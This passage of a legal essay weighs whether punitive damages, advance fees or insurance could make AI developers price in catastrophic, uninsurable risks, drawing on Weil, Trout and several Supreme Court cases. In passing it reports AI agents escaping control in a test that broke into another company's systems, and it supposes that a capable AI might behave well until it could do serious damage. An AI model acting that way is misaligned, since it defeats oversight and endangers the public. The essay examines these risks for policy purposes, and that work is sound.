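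If companies can't deserve anything, the term for desert drops out of the model, and the best total damages equal the cost of the accident divided by the chance of liability. This is Polinsky and Shavell's rule, so we don't need a new theory of damages for companies that can't be guilty.

Diamond's model supports Weil less on near misses. It counts only behaviour that ends in an accident, an assumption Diamond sums up as "no harm, no foul". A test that nearly caused a catastrophe would add nothing to damages beyond the harm it did. Diamond also quotes the instructions to the Exxon Valdez jury, which let jurors find recklessness only if the particular danger the defendant knew about had actually occurred. Under those instructions, OpenAI could have been found reckless about break-ins in July, but not about any larger disaster, whatever its managers knew.

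He also considers people who ignore a risk, as some drunk drivers do. A bigger penalty won't make a drunk man drive better, but it may make him think before he starts drinking. An AI company that is used to closing alarms without reading them may be similar, and a large award would work mainly by getting its attention. But juries will sometimes mistake a careful company for one that ignores risks, and the more often they do, the more they push careful companies into wasteful precautions.

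### Penalizing something that isn't a person

In *Making Sense of Corporate Criminals*, the law professor Will Thomas sorts defences of corporate criminal law into economic, moral agency and political theories. Some of these theories apply to punitive damages better than others.

In economic theories, criminal law is one more way of discouraging harmful conduct, and a company's moral agency matters no more than it does when the company signs a contract. Thomas thinks these theories undermine themselves, because if criminal law has no special moral role, prosecutors have little reason to accept its high standard of proof. Punitive damages mostly avoid this problem because they already belong to civil law. Sepinwall suggests that the state may penalize a non-person whenever the penalty is likely to deter, which could also justify punitive damages without desert.

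Her suggestion needs a limit. If deterrence were all that mattered, a court could fine a blameless developer heavily to deter its rivals. The developer might have no complaint if it isn't a person, but its employees and owners would. The multiplier sets a limit without relying on desert, because a company pays only for risks it created, and its expected payments shouldn't exceed the expected harm.

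Thomas credits moral agency theories, such as those of French and Pettit, with taking the moral side of criminal law seriously. But these theories depend on settling what moral agency is, and philosophers haven't done that even for human beings.

Thomas prefers political theories, which start from what the state owes to its citizens. On these theories, when a company does serious wrong, the state lets the victims down if it says nothing, whether or not the company has a conscience. Samuel Buell, one of the scholars Thomas discusses, thinks a court that convicts a corporation announces that the organization "has arranged itself badly". A court could say that about OpenAI's broken reporting line without attributing remorse to OpenAI. Thomas also argues that companies already have many of the legal advantages of persons, so letting them escape the criminal law would be unfair to everyone else.

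Albert Alschuler has compared corporate punishment to the old English practice of forfeiting the cart wheel that ran somebody over. A company, unlike a wheel, can change its conduct in response to rules, and Thomas thinks this is why it can take part in criminal law. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, he also holds that sanctions are fair only if the offender had a fair opportunity to avoid the harm. OpenAI had that opportunity if it could have monitored its July test. But this condition excludes strict liability, and a verdict can affirm that Hugging Face was wronged without costing OpenAI billions. Political theories therefore offer little support for the enormous sums Weil needs, though they do support condemnation, which he can do without.

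Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, criticize how lawyers and philosophers have argued about corporate agency. They complain that the century-long search for a corporate soul has left the authorities reluctant to use formal sanctions against serious corporate wrongdoing, and that many theorists first decide that companies must be responsible and then look for a theory that makes them so. They would accept a criminal law that rests on corporate moral agency or one that treats it as irrelevant, as long as lawmakers choose one.

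The July incident does little to support the complaint about delay. US federal courts have convicted companies since the 1909 rebates case without settling the philosophical question, and prosecutors' main difficulty with the hacking law is that it requires intent. Caulfield and Laufer's demand for a clear decision is more useful, because a legislature that adopted Weil's scheme would be treating moral agency as irrelevant and should say so.

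### What the name does

"Punitive damages" is a bad name for a payment that isn't meant to punish. If a jury ordered OpenAI to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, most people would think the jury had found OpenAI guilty of something terrible, and an explanation from the judge would change few minds. Weil accepts that other lawyers think punitive damages express society's disapproval, and that the recklessness requirement makes sense on that view.

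A legislature could give the award another name, such as Markel's "deterrence damages", and the change might have practical effects. Weil wants insurers to examine each developer's risks, but they have little reason to do so while California forbids insurance against punitive damages. If the award were a charge for risk, the state would have no reason for the ban.

Jurors may punish even if the award is described as a deterrent. In 2000 Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman reported that people didn't choose larger penalties for wrongdoing they learned was harder to detect, although the deterrence multiplier depends entirely on the chance of detection. The economist Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors a version of Polinsky and Shavell's formula for the multiplier, and many failed to apply it correctly. A judge who set the amount after the jury had decided the facts might do better, but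 both defendants and plaintiffs could object to losing the jury's decision on the amount.

A deeper objection is that some risks shouldn't have a price. Markel describes the message of cost internalization as "pay for the mess you made", after which you may go on making it. That seems right for a factory that leaks dye into a river, but wrong for a company that would risk everyone's life because it can afford the bill. Retributive damages instead convey that the conduct is forbidden.

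Weil can reply that a price is better than the present arrangement, in which the gamble costs the developer nothing beyond its own losses. He also doesn't want liability to replace other rules, and told Filan that lawmakers can regulate too, so long as they state that the regulations don't displace lawsuits. A state could therefore ban the gambles that nobody should take and charge for the rest, much as it bans drunk driving and makes sober drivers pay for their accidents. But then the bans would control the worst risks, which Weil designed his damages to cover.

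### What the courts and the Constitution allow

Under present law, punitive damages depend on blame in two ways. They require malice or recklessness, and judges reviewing the amount consider how reprehensible the conduct was. Weil wants state courts or legislatures to drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but he doesn't expect courts to do it. He told Filan that courts ignored Polinsky and Shavell, who are much more prestigious than he is. Courts also couldn't easily make an exception for AI alone, so they would have to change the rule for every kind of accident. Legislatures could limit the change to AI, but Weil says they almost never pass laws that make suing easier.

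The limits on size come from the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, so a state can't abolish them. In 1996 the Supreme Court threw out a $2 million award against BMW, which had sold a man a repainted car as new, costing him about $4,000. The justices told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law provides for similar conduct. In 2003, in a case against the insurer State Farm, the Court added that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, though a particularly egregious act that did little economic harm might justify more. The Utah courts had defended the award partly by arguing that State Farm would face punishment in only one case out of 50,000. The Court gave no weight to this argument, which is close to Polinsky and Shavell's.

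If Hugging Face lost $5 million in July, nine times its loss would be $45 million, but Weil's formula could easily produce a punitive award of $1 billion, or 200 times the loss. The comparison with civil penalties would make that award even harder to justify, because California's penalties are so small.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is an even bigger obstacle. An Oregon jury awarded $79.5 million in punitive damages to a smoker's widow after her lawyer asked the jurors to think of all the other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people who aren't parties to the case. It added that the potential harm a court may consider is harm to the plaintiff.

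Almost none of the victims of an AI catastrophe would be parties to the lawsuit. In Weil's drug trial, each participant would receive $20 million, but if the catastrophe would have harmed eight billion people equally, each participant's own share of the $2 billion risk is 25 cents.

The Court's reasons apply to Weil's scheme to different degrees. The Court worried that Philip Morris couldn't defend itself against people who weren't in court, for example by showing that some of them had known that smoking was dangerous. Losing such defenses would matter little to a developer, since nobody could argue that the whole world had accepted the risk. But the Court also worried that jurors would have to guess how many other victims there were and how badly they had been hurt, and a jury estimating the cost of a hypothetical catastrophe would have to guess much more.

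The decision does let jurors consider the danger to others when they judge how reprehensible the defendant was. A lawyer could tell a jury about the risk to eight billion people as evidence that OpenAI behaved terribly, but not as a number to multiply when calculating damages. So under current law, the risk of catastrophe can count only as a reason to blame the company, and Weil's argument was meant to avoid relying on blame.

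Thomas Colby, a law professor, thinks states may still award damages for harm to people outside the case if they make clear that the damages aren't punitive. Markel doubted this, because it would leave defendants with a right that any state could cancel by relabelling the damages, but he had no objection if Colby was right. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, says the Supreme Court has all but rejected economic deterrence in favour of retribution, though states keep some freedom to adopt deterrence as a goal. Weil hopes a statute would satisfy due process by giving companies fair notice. Notice would help with the size of the award, but it is hard to see how it would justify an award for harm to people outside the case.

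### Trout's fee

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Cristian Trout (2024) proposes charging developers in advance instead of relying on damages. He objects that the awards Weil proposes would be unprecedented and perhaps unconstitutional, and makes three other criticisms that would apply even if the Supreme Court allowed such awards.

One problem, which Weil concedes, is that the small incidents meant to trigger the awards may be rare. OpenAI's many losses of control suggest that today's agents often misbehave in ways people notice, but a more capable system might behave well until it could do serious damage. A company could also learn to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Weil would lower the damages where the same precautions wouldn't have reduced both dangers, but that helps only if a jury can tell when that is the case.

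Trout also expects courts to improvise their estimates of the risk, and those estimates to vary widely. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula, in which damages rise with the number of items an incident matches on a list of ways that AI could kill everyone. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary and that many of the items aren't simply true or false. Filan suggested that experts could instead spend a year looking for simple rules that approximate Weil's formula. Weil liked the idea but said nobody could do it yet.

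Finally, Trout thinks these awards would give developers such a faint and confusing signal that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. Karpoff and Lott's study of share prices strengthens this worry because it found that punitive awards are hard to predict. If a company can't tell how much a better sandbox would reduce a future award, it has little reason to pay for one.

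Under Trout's plan, a developer would pay the government a fee for each large training run, and in return the government would cover the uninsurable harms. The fee would depend on the computing power used, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and on experts' estimates of the risk. The experts would include the developers, who have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each person's honest answer is the one most likely to earn the reward.

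Trout criticizes the US for basing its fees for nuclear power stations on each plant's maximum output, which gave operators no reason to be more careful. His own fee could have a similar fault. Unless the survey rated each developer separately, two developers that use the same computing power might pay the same even if only one monitors its agents. Weil's method does better here because a failure is evidence about the particular system that failed.

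*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends an arrangement for AI similar to the one for US nuclear accidents, in which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a badly designed government guarantee would encourage developers to take more risk, since somebody else would pay, while a good one would work like a tax on uninsurable risk. No government would be left to honour the guarantee after human extinction, and only the charge developers pay for it in advance could make them more careful about that risk.

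Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which Weil would again defend strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. But anyone whose only objection to his scheme is that companies can't deserve punishment could support an advance fee, because charging one doesn't imply wrongdoing.

### Who pays a charge?

Shareholders lose the same amount whether a court calls their company's payment a punishment or a cost, but Polinsky and Shavell think the purpose of the payment matters. If the aim is to punish, shareholders and customers are the wrong people to pay. They are the right people if the aim is to make the price of AI reflect its risks, because they own or use what creates the risk.

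Guido Calabresi, a federal appeals judge, made a similar point about cities in 2000. New York police had strip-searched a woman after a minor arrest, and a jury awarded her $19,645 in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. Calabresi agreed that the Newport decision meant the city didn't have to pay the $5 million. But he added that few victims of such searches ever sue, so the city pays for only a fraction of the harm it does. An extra award to cover the rest would be a cost of the city's policing, and charging it to taxpayers would be no more unfair than charging them for the city's other costs. The argument is stronger against a company, whose owners chose to invest. Weil doubts that it would work against a government, since officials who lose public money may not change what they do.

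Punitive damages needn't all go to one plaintiff. Weil told Filan that perhaps some of the money should go elsewhere, and Sharkey has proposed that states use their share of punitive awards to compensate society for harms beyond the plaintiff's.

It is harder to justify making damages depend on luck. Suppose ten developers each run a test with an expected uninsurable cost of $1 billion, and one test in ten leads to a lawsuit over a near miss. For expected payments to match the risk, the developer that is sued must pay $10 billion and the other nine nothing. This would be outrageous as punishment, because all ten did the same thing, but as a charge it is fair when judged in advance, since each developer faced a one-in-ten chance of a $10 billion bill.

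A pension saver who owns a little of every company would hardly care whether one paid $10 billion or ten paid $1 billion each. An employee of the one that paid $10 billion would care, because she could lose her job over a risk that nine rivals also took. Calling the payment a cost therefore helps when the payers can spread their losses, but does little for those who can't. An advance fee like Trout's, or an insurance premium, would be better for her because every developer would pay when it took the risk.

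A charge must also change what companies do. Weil told Filan that his rule could succeed without any company ever paying, if the prospect of liability made them all careful enough. Shareholders and customers would then bear only the cost of the extra precautions, which would not be a punishment. But if managers ignored the threat because their own pay and jobs were safe, courts would be taking billions from shareholders without making anyone safer. A retributivist who believes in corporate guilt could still defend the award as deserved, but someone who had defended it only as a deterrent would no longer have a reason to.
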